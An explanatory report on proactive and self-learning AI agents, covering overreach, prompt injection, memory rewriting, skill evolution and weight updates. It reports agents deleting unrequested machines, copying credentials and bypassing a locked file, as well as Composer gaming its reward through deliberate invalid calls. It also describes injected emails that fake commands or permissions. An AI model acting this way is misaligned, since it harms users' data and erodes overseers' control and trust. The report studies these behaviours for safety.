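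### Overreach within a requested task

The best-documented cases of overreach in real work come from coding agents that were working on a user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes replaying coding sessions by the company's staff from partway through, with the new model and its predecessor each continuing the work. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although OpenAI says the absolute rate stayed low. The company attributes this behaviour to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treats an action as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it.

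In one session, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking. It killed active processes on those machines and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone, and stopped when the user objected. In another session, the user asked the model to keep a data-processing job running. The job could not read its files, so the model searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine.

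Outside developers soon reported similar trouble, and Ticong (2026) describes three complaints in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. One developer said the model finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for and deleted files from his home directory. These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody has confirmed a common flaw.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, came closer to testing unrequested work. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had an AI continue in the user's place. In one test, this stand-in user asked only "how" and "why" questions, so any change the agent made to the files was unrequested. Of the three models tested, Kimi K3 treated such questions as instructions most often, at about twice the rate of the next model. Overreach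 averaged a mild 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 across all their tests, and roughly seven in ten sessions received the lowest possible score.

In all these cases, a user was present at the start and had said something about the work. When an agent starts a task itself, nobody has stated a goal or limit for it, unless the owner wrote general rules in advance. A model that takes silence as permission will then treat almost any action as allowed. The virtual-machine case also ended because a user noticed and objected, which a sleeping owner cannot do.

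Some evidence suggests that agents overstep less often when the prompt states their limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark of harmless coding tasks to measure actions that go beyond what the user authorised. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code took such actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out the authorised scope, and in 17.1% when it did not. The agent seems to have relied on the stated scope instead of working out sensible limits from the task.

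But writing the limits down is not always enough. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, an agent had to edit a file that the system had locked. When they added an explicit ban on bypassing the lock, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it, but Kimi K3 continued. None of these studies measured overreach in work that an agent had started itself, so the risk there is an inference. That inference seems reasonable for agents that can change files or send messages, but much weaker for agents whose background tools can only read.

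### The wrong source of the trigger

An event trigger fires no matter who causes the event. Anyone who knows the owner's email address can start the mail assistant at any hour by sending a message. If someone sends 500 emails, the owner pays for 500 model calls.

The sender of an email can also try to steer the assistant. The model reads the email alongside the owner's standing instructions and may mistake a sentence in the email for a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, an email that looks like an invoice might contain an instruction to forward the owner's last bank statement to the "accounts department".

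The same trick can work on an assistant that acts only on request, but the attacker must wait until the owner asks about the mail, and the owner may be watching then. With an event trigger, the attacker chooses the time. An agent that reviews the inbox on a timer reads the message at its next check.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. From these cases and earlier research, it derived 14 kinds of situation that push agents towards doing so. Twelve are ordinary pressures of delegated work. The other two involve malicious content, which either commands a forbidden action or misleads the agent about what it may do. The misleading kind may be harder to spot because it need not contain an order. For example, an email might falsely state that the owner has approved all refunds under £100. An agent that accepts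 this will treat those refunds as authorised, and if it saves the false permission to memory, it can keep acting on it after the email is gone.

Models have become better at withstanding known attacks. On OpenAI's test of resistance to instructions hidden in search results and the output of other tools, GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. On attacks through connected apps, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000.

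But a score of 0.910 is less reassuring for an agent that reads everything it receives. If it means that each hostile message has an independent 9% chance of working, an attacker who sends ten has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be higher, because attackers adapt to a model's defences, or lower, because a harness may block the action even when the model has been fooled.

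### What the agent sees

An agent must observe a great deal of unrelated activity to notice a need that nobody has mentioned. Tang and colleagues captured their volunteers' screens once a second, producing as many as 1.8 million images over 500 hours. They filtered out sensitive applications such as banking, used a model to look for names and passwords, and let volunteers delete any image without giving a reason. They still warn that such records could be used for surveillance. Users of commercial assistants may get none of these protections.

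Better help also tends to require more observation. Tang and colleagues' models predicted needs more accurately when they had a longer history and a memory of the person's habits. In Pei and colleagues' test, models that consulted the user's records more often tended to give more acceptable help. This gives developers a reason to ask for wider access, although the extra reading may not have caused the improvement.

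Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which discusses OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, raises the concern that assistants will create new sets of data about people and store them where those people can't reach them. The organisation also worries that governments will seek access to the data, and asks what happens to data about a user's family or employer. Someone who uses a mail assistant may have agreed to let it read everything, but the accountant, the landlord and the colleague who wrote about an illness have not. They may not know that the assistant exists, and if they don't, they can't object or ask it to forget what they wrote.

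An agent could replace some of its watching with questions, which its user could at least refuse to answer. But Wu and colleagues warn that an agent trained to gather preferences could ask intrusive questions or keep the answers longer than the user expects. Asking the user also doesn't protect the other people whose messages are in the inbox.

An agent can exceed a user's wishes by reading data, even if it changes nothing. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes unrequested actions, such as phoning an airport, from unrequested access to data, such as looking through a user's bank activity while helping to budget for a trip. This access might improve the budget, and the user might never learn how the agent arrived at it. Read-only tools like those OpenAI gives its dots for background research would prevent the phone call,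 but would still allow the agent to read the bank account if it were connected.

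## How agents change while their model stays fixed

An agent that misjudges what its user wants can sometimes learn from being corrected, even if its model never changes. Most agents run on models with frozen weights, meaning parameters that don't change after release. Such an agent has to store what it learns in its persistent state, which consists of the notes, tools and instructions it carries from one task to the next.

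### The update function

A self-evolving agent updates its own persistent state from the results of its work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the process with one formula:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

- θ is the agent before the update. It has four parts: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which sets the order of steps and who does each one. Many machine-learning papers use θ for the weights alone, but here the weights are only one part of it.
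- τ is the trajectory, the record of the situations the agent met and the actions it took.
- r is the feedback, such as a test result, a user's reaction or the agent's own criticism of its work.
- f is the update function, the procedure that turns these three inputs into a new version of the agent.
- θ′ is the new version, which handles the next task.

The cycle then repeats with θ′ in place of θ. If the weights are frozen, f can change only the memory, tools and workflow, so the model in θ′ is the same as in θ.

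Suppose the mail assistant books a call with the accountant for nine on Tuesday, and its owner moves the call to eleven. Here θ is the assistant as it was before the booking, τ contains the request, the calendar search and the booking, and r is the owner's change. The function f could be an extra model call that the harness makes after each task, with a prompt to record anything worth keeping. The model writes one line, so θ′ is the same assistant with that line added to its memory.

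A designer tries to choose an f that makes the agent perform as well as possible over a whole series of tasks. The result depends on how the designer measures performance. An assistant scored on how rarely its owner changes a booking could improve its score by making fewer bookings.

In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for self-evolution: the change must come from experience, it must have a lasting effect on behaviour, and the agent must do some of the exploring or reflecting on its own initiative. They accept that full self-evolution without human help is still a goal, so they also include systems that only partly meet the conditions.

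### From a correction to a rule

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides memory management into stages, starting with writing. An agent has to be selective about what it writes, because saving everything fills its store with trivia and mistakes, and saving too little loses evidence it may need. In Mem0, a widely used memory system, the model extracts facts from recent conversation, then adds each fact to the store, merges it with an existing entry or deletes an entry that it contradicts. The mail assistant might write an episodic memory, which is a record of one event: "Booked accountant for Tuesday 9:00. Owner moved it to 11:00 because of the school run."

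The next stage, consolidation, turns episodes into general facts or procedures. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent in a simulated household recorded how it had used a desk lamp on one task. Tasks with other objects supported the record, and the agent later restated it without listing those objects. After its owner has moved two more early bookings, both on school mornings, the mail assistant similarly merges its three notes into one rule, "Owner does not take meetings before ten." The rule is shorter and easier to apply, but it leaves out the school run.

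At the retrieval stage, the agent searches its store for entries relevant to the current task and adds them to the model's input. Suppose that in August a hospital offers the owner an appointment at 8:40. The assistant finds its rule about early meetings, so it declines and books a slot for five weeks later. The rule should not have applied, because the schools are closed and the owner would have gone to the hospital at any hour. Storage, retrieval and use of the memory all worked, but the owner is worse off than with an assistant that had learned nothing.

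An agent can forget an entry by deleting it, letting it expire after a set time, or ranking it lower in searches while keeping it on file. A system that forgets what it seldom uses would still keep this rule, because the assistant applies it every week. New evidence may not fix the rule either. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated trading tasks in which a relationship the agents had learned later changed. None of the memory or skill methods tested reliably revised the agents' old rule.

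### When rewriting damages memory

The loss of the school run is an example of a wider problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that models often group experiences that don't belong together, drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fit a lesson too closely to a few examples.

In one experiment, researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. By the tenth round, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. Some decline was expected because the researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved. But when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19, so the repeated rewriting probably caused most of the decline.

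The researchers also let four models manage their own memories inside a coding agent. All four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. GPT-5.5 rose only from 78% to 80% before falling to 68%. Measuring from the peaks somewhat exaggerates the declines, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both ended ten points below their scores without memory.

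A further test compared ways of updating the store. Accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old entries, 64.0% when it could add and delete entries but not edit them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records. Keeping raw records isn't a complete solution, because they grow without limit and eventually exceed what fits in the model's input. But an assistant that kept its three original notes beside the rule could have checked them before turning down the hospital.

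### Tools and skills that agents write

An agent can also save working code. It writes a program for one task, tests it, stores it with a description and calls it when a similar task comes up. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, added a program to its library only after checking that it worked in the game. It could also combine simple programs into more complex ones.

The mail assistant could write and save a program that finds times when colleagues in London and New York are all free. The next request of this kind would then take one tool call instead of a dozen calendar searches. But saved code also preserves its author's assumptions. If the program uses a fixed five-hour time difference, it will be off by an hour for part of March, when American clocks have changed and British ones have not.

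Many agents now store procedures as skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and loads the rest if the skill looks useful (Tao, Wu and colleagues, *Skill∞*, 2026). It may therefore never use a good skill that has a vague description.

Skills that an agent writes for itself can make it worse. In *SkillsBench* (2026), an agent wrote a skill in one session and used it in a fresh one. Across three set-ups, agents with these skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than agents with none, whereas human-curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which used a different benchmark, self-written skills helped, though less than human-written ones.

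Tao and colleagues made an agent's self-written skills much more useful by having the agent test them. The agent runs a skill on practice tasks, uses the records to work out why attempts failed, and writes one or two revised versions. It scores these and sends them to a separate reviewer, which rejects trivial or unusable changes. The agent then picks a version to develop further, or stops.

On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% with the resulting skills, 56.4% with human-written ones and 54.5% with skills from SkillEvolver, an earlier method that follows a fixed procedure. Testing probably matters because a model that writes a skill without testing it can only record what it already knows.

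The optimisation procedure is also a skill, so the agent can revise it. Without these revisions to the procedure, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with human-written skills. The agent cannot edit the scoring, which follows Russell and Norvig's advice to keep a learning agent's performance standard outside the agent.

### Searching for a better workflow

A workflow can change in its wording or its structure. To change the wording, a model can write several versions of an instruction, try each on sample tasks and keep the best. *AFlow* (2024) searches over the structure as well. It represents a workflow as model calls joined by code that determines which call runs next and under what conditions. The search can use ready-made operations, such as reviewing a draft or combining several answers.

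AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring a large number of options without trying them all:

1. Choose an earlier version of the workflow, favouring those with good scores but sometimes trying others.
2. Have a model propose a change to it.
3. Run the changed version on sample questions and score the results.
4. Record the score, so that it influences which version the search picks next.

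*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) describes one AFlow search limited to 20 rounds. The search cost about $44 and produced a workflow written as a Python program.

For the mail assistant, a search might start with one model call that drafts and sends a reply. It might then find that adding a second call to check the draft's dates against the calendar prevents wrong bookings. Or it might split scheduling and writing between two agents. The search needs tasks with known good outcomes, and one person's inbox provides few, so it suits a developer with many test cases better than an assistant learning from a single owner.

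Other systems apply the same approach to the whole harness. *SoL-Pi* (2026) began with 152 proposed directions for making a harness more efficient. In each search, it made a change, ran a fixed experiment, and then kept, revised or discarded the change. *VERSE* (2026) gives its agent a tool that runs the current and edited harnesses on the same tasks several times, because one good run may be luck.

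Proposing changes may be easier than choosing between them. When Lin and colleagues let an agent propose four skill updates at a time instead of one, the best proposal improved, but the gap between it and the update the agent kept also widened. Stricter acceptance tests made the agent more cautious but no better at recognising a good update. They cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agent then missed better versions 16.5% of the time, compared with never under the looser rule.

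### Learning from feedback at work

Agents often get feedback during ordinary work, as when a customer accepts a solution or a manager corrects a draft. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether such feedback is enough to teach an agent with frozen weights. The tests used the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The agent must search about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

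The model, Mistral Large, attempted 97 tasks four times each under three conditions. In the baseline, it could search the documents but remembered nothing between attempts. In the second condition, it was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. It then wrote a lesson, and after a failure it could record what to avoid but not guess the right answer. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

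Both memories started empty, and the agent attempted every task once before repeating any. It could save lessons only after a conversation ended, which kept it from storing mistakes it had confidently made partway through.

| Condition | Successes in 388 attempts | First round, of 97 | Fourth round, of 97 | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 25 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Told only success or failure | 40 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
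| Given corrections | 66 | 9 | 23 | 32 |

One-bit feedback raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

The standard version of τ-bench would not have shown this, because it resets the agent between attempts. Its attempts are independent, so they measure reliability, or whether the agent can solve the same task every time. When memory carries over, a failed first attempt can improve the second, and the test measures learning instead. The benchmark's strictest score, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts, was 3.1% in all three conditions. That score does not count a task that the agent fails once and then solves three times.

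The memories also helped other models. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it could read the memory Claude Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 17.0% while building its own from corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31.4% with Mistral's memory, up from 24.8% without any memory.

Because the tasks were repeated, the agent may have been storing answers more than learning. Tablan and colleagues reply that each lesson describes a situation and an action, that the simulated customer varies between attempts, and that a different model can use the lessons. The last point is weak because the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so answers stored in plain English would have helped it too.

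Their results also suggest that lessons rarely helped with different tasks. The agent did about as well as the baseline in the first round, even though its memory held lessons from nearly all the other tasks by the end. The researchers think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to handle a recurring problem, which would be useful in banking or email, but it gives little reason to expect improvement on new problems. Each condition ran only once, the feedback was always correct, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

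The agent with corrections failed all four attempts at three of the 13 tasks that the baseline solved at least once. Chance could explain this, but the researchers accept that a rule general enough to be useful can be wrongly applied to a similar-looking situation. To limit such errors, they had the agent write rules in the form "WHEN this situation, THEN this action" and name what distinguishes the situation from others like it. The mail assistant's owner would not have lost a hospital appointment if the assistant's rule had been "WHEN a routine meeting falls on a school morning, THEN book it after ten". But the assistant could write that rule only if it knew about the school run, and a moved calendar entry doesn't show why it was moved.

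### What deletion leaves behind

Learning outside the weights has practical advantages. A single correction can affect the next task without a training run. The owner can read the rule about early meetings and see why the assistant declined the hospital's offer, which would be much harder if the lesson were spread across billions of weights. The owner can also delete the rule.

Deleting the information behind a rule is harder. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of a woman who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening, the assistant writes a summary of the day and saves the code as a separate fact. A week later, it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If she deletes her original message, the code may remain in the summary, the saved fact and the profile entry.

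The researchers tested this by requesting the deletion of 71 secrets planted in conversations, then simulating an attacker who had every stored file and the system's current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of them. Encrypting each record separately and destroying the deleted record's key still left 67 secrets readable in other memories. In the version of Mem0 they examined, the delete function copied the old text into a history table.

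An agent can leak deleted information even when no one attacks it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting only the stored record had no effect on its test results, because the information still appeared in the agent's answers, summaries and plans. Users may also have to delete the same information in several places. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps.

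The notes about the school run explain the mail assistant's rule against early meetings. If the owner deletes those notes, the rule stays in effect, and so does any scheduling program the assistant has written with ten o'clock as its earliest start.

Ameur and colleagues built a system that also makes a memory unreadable if the model wrote it with the deleted message in its input, since the memory might contain a trace of that message. None of the 71 secrets survived, but the system also erased a lot of harmless memory. If a user deletes 1% of messages at random, a memory based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about 0.99ᶠ. That is 96% for a memory based on four messages, but only 27% for one based on 130. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.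 The agent can rebuild some of the lost memories from the remaining messages, but this takes more model calls. In this test, the shorter windows also produced better answers.

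## How models learn in their weights after release

The mail assistant stores its rule against early meetings as text. A provider could instead train the model, adjusting its weights until it no longer proposes early meetings. The rule would then take up no space in the model's input, and the assistant would never fail to retrieve it. But the same adjustment might change how the model handles other work.

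### One update from start to finish

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on what its users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version of the model.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards, which are numbers that score the model's behaviour.
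3. It calculates how to adjust all the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

The reported gains are modest. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

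Mistakes in the second step can teach the model bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures no longer counted against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks better than simulations do, but this works only for tricks that users notice or the company monitors.

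An update can also change far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights, a rank-32 adapter adds the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 32 and the other 32 by 4,096. Training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A provider could give each customer a separate adapter, and removing it would restore the original model.

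*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter while the agent was working. One process runs the agent and stores each attempt, with its score, in a buffer. A second process draws random batches from the buffer, updates the adapter and loads it into the running system. Each attempt can contribute to many updates, which helps when data are scarce. But the model keeps changing, so old attempts become a poor guide to what it would do now. With one training method, results improved as the limit on how long attempts could stay in the buffer rose to 25 updates, but collapsed when the limit was 50.

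### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so learning one task can ruin its performance on another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums that involved the number one until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 sums that involved two, and after a single round it could no longer answer the first set properly.

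A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose training on task A leaves both weights at 1, and that the error on task A is

10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²

Task A depends heavily on the first weight and very little on the second. The error on task B is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)², so any two weights that add up to 4 solve it. Ordinary training on task B raises both weights equally until each reaches 2, which increases the error on task A from 0 to 10.1. Weights of 1 and 3 would also have solved task B, with an error of only 0.4 on task A.

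### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a way to steer training towards such solutions in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Their method, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on weight i. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

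Fᵢ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, researchers run the model on examples from the old task. For each example, they calculate how fast the log of the probability of the answer changes as weight i changes. They then square these rates and average them. If Fᵢ is large, a small change to the weight has a large effect on the model's answers. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough for a reasonably stable estimate on a standard set of small images.

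In the two-weight example, suitable values are 20 for F₁ and 0.2 for F₂. With λ at 1, training ends with weights of about 1.02 and 2.80. The error on task A is 0.33 instead of 10.1, and the error on task B is 0.03.

Real models benefit less, partly because some weights matter to both tasks, and λ can then only trade one task against the other. The penalty also treats each weight separately. As *Continual Learning* (2020) explains, the diagonal has one value per weight, whereas the full matrix has one for every pair. If the old task depended only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would not affect the old task, but the penalty would still resist the change. The approximation is also reliable only near the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived it for two tasks, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021)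 notes that its use for longer sequences is in dispute.

The penalty is harder to apply to language models because the "old task" is everything the model could already do. It protects only the abilities exercised by the examples used to estimate Fᵢ. A provider that used only coding and email examples might not notice the model getting worse at Welsh.

Another remedy, rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training data. It doesn't require estimating how important each weight is, but the developer must have kept suitable old data or be able to generate a substitute.

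### What a model can learn from

A deployed agent rarely has anyone to supply correct answers. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes several substitutes. A model can train on synthetic variants of inputs it is unsure about, or on a curriculum of practice problems related to the one it has to solve. It can also answer a question many times and treat the majority answer as correct, though this reinforces any mistake it makes most of the time. Most of these methods train for one problem or a fixed set of problems and then reset the weights, so the agent doesn't retain what it learned.

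A model can help write its own updates. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger and colleagues had a model turn new material into training examples and choose some of the training settings. They rewarded it when the resulting update improved its performance.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training makes better-than-average attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

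GRPO needs repeated attempts from the same starting point, which a researcher can get by resetting a test database. That makes it hard to use on live work, where the mail assistant can't send the accountant 16 versions of one invitation. Fallah and colleagues therefore used methods that can learn from a single attempt. One, SDPO, uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as feedback on the attempt, and training moves the ordinary copy's word choices closer to the teacher's.

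### Context, weights or both

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared learning in context with learning in weights. They tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a suite of simulated apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model received the tasks in each environment one at a time, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

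The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It learned from the attempts and their outcomes before moving to the next task, so the score measures whether earlier tasks helped with later ones. To learn in context, the agent kept records of past attempts in its input. To learn in weights, it trained an adapter with GRPO or SDPO. The table shows average success rates under the record-selection policy that worked best without weight updates. This policy kept at most one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space was full.

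| What changes | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

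Keeping past attempts in context helped far more than changing the weights. Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised average success by only 2.2 points, which is small given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. GRPO helped most with the weakest of the four policies for choosing records, raising success from 43.5% to 49.8% and improving results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. It added only 1.1 to 2.4 points with the other three.

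Weight updates also changed how the agent used its experience. With past attempts in context, the agent spent less time exploring familiar surroundings, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Updating the weights with GRPO as well made it run queries again. In one attempt at splitting a $119 electricity bill four ways, the agent that learned only in context asked each roommate for $31.25. The agent that also used GRPO asked for the correct $29.75 and checked the requests before finishing. The researchers didn't test whether the extra checks caused the higher success rates.

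The experiment used one fairly small model and at most 44 tasks in a row. A longer sequence might favour learning in weights, because records eventually fill the context. The main results also don't show whether training on these tasks made the model worse at anything else.

### When weight updates do better

Fallah and colleagues got the opposite result on an adversarial task. Their agent had to follow complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting its attacks as the agent improved. After 100 scenarios, Qwen3-8B resisted 27.2% of attacks without training, 24.1% with past examples in its context, and 75.2% with SDPO updates. The version with SDPO updates also forgot about half as much as the one that learned in context.

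SDPO was the best method in this study but often unhelpful in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Knowing where files are in a repository is useful on the next task, but a record of an earlier attack may not help against a new one. Resisting persuasion is more like a habit, and it may be easier to train a model to do it than to describe how.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on different kinds of change, again with Qwen3-8B. In a test on three unrelated subjects in sequence, a method that only rewrote the prompt gained almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology. A form of self-distillation called SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

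The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether a model could learn new facts without damaging its knowledge of unchanged ones. SDFT did badly, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO coped better with changing facts but got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was noisy.

These results give no reason to expect one update method to suit every lesson. Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of the settings they tested, but a larger model might make better use of the same prompts. Even in their experiments, written guidance raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step email tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%.

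### How much agents learn without weight updates

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, all with frozen weights, in *Continual Learning Bench*. The benchmark covers six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

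A strong model might do well without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system both with its accumulated experience and from a fresh start on every question, then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. The table shows some of the results.

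| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
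| ACE, an evolving playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results only partly support this. Keeping the full history beat ACE, and it beat the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. However, Mem0 matched it in gain when both used GPT-5.4, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did better, gaining 9.4% against 6.2%. Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, or generalised from misleading patterns.

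*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives similar evidence for longer projects. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five linked assignments. Feedback and revision helped most systems, but often not enough for them to complete a whole series.

These benchmarks show that current agents learn poorly from experience. Asawa and colleagues didn't test weight updates, so their results can't show that updating the weights would work better.

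### Do products learn continuously?

Cursor comes closest among widely used products. It retrains both Composer and its code-completion model, Tab. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect data for the next training step, which it calls fast for the industry. But users still share a version of each model that stays fixed until Cursor replaces it. Composer also has numbered releases, such as Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes. The large providers likewise sell numbered models, including those in the table above. Chat assistants normally remember a user's preferences through stored text.

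One reason is the amount of data and hardware that training needs. Jackson and colleagues say that feedback from real use is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. Cursor can gather billions of tokens from its many users, but one person's inbox would provide far less. Fallah and colleagues used two high-end graphics processors in their experiment, one to run an 8-billion-parameter model and one to train it.

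Sharing one model among all users spreads the cost, but a model trained on everyone's mail might reveal one person's door code to another. Giving each user a separate adapter would reduce that risk, but removing one message's influence could still require retraining the adapter without that message.

Forgetting and the need for safety testing are also reasons to use fixed versions. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) warns that an update can silently change behaviour that an operator has already tested. Updates can also make safety evaluations out of date, since training on experience can weaken a model's refusals as well as its skills. With a release every five hours, a two-week outside evaluation would describe a version more than 60 releases old by the time it finished. Automated tests can keep up with that schedule, but they find only the problems they were built to detect. With fixed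 versions, a provider can finish its tests before release and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

### Is weight learning needed?

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI can improve only so much by imitating human data. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the effects of their actions. A health assistant, for example, might follow a person's sleep and activity for months and learn which advice works.

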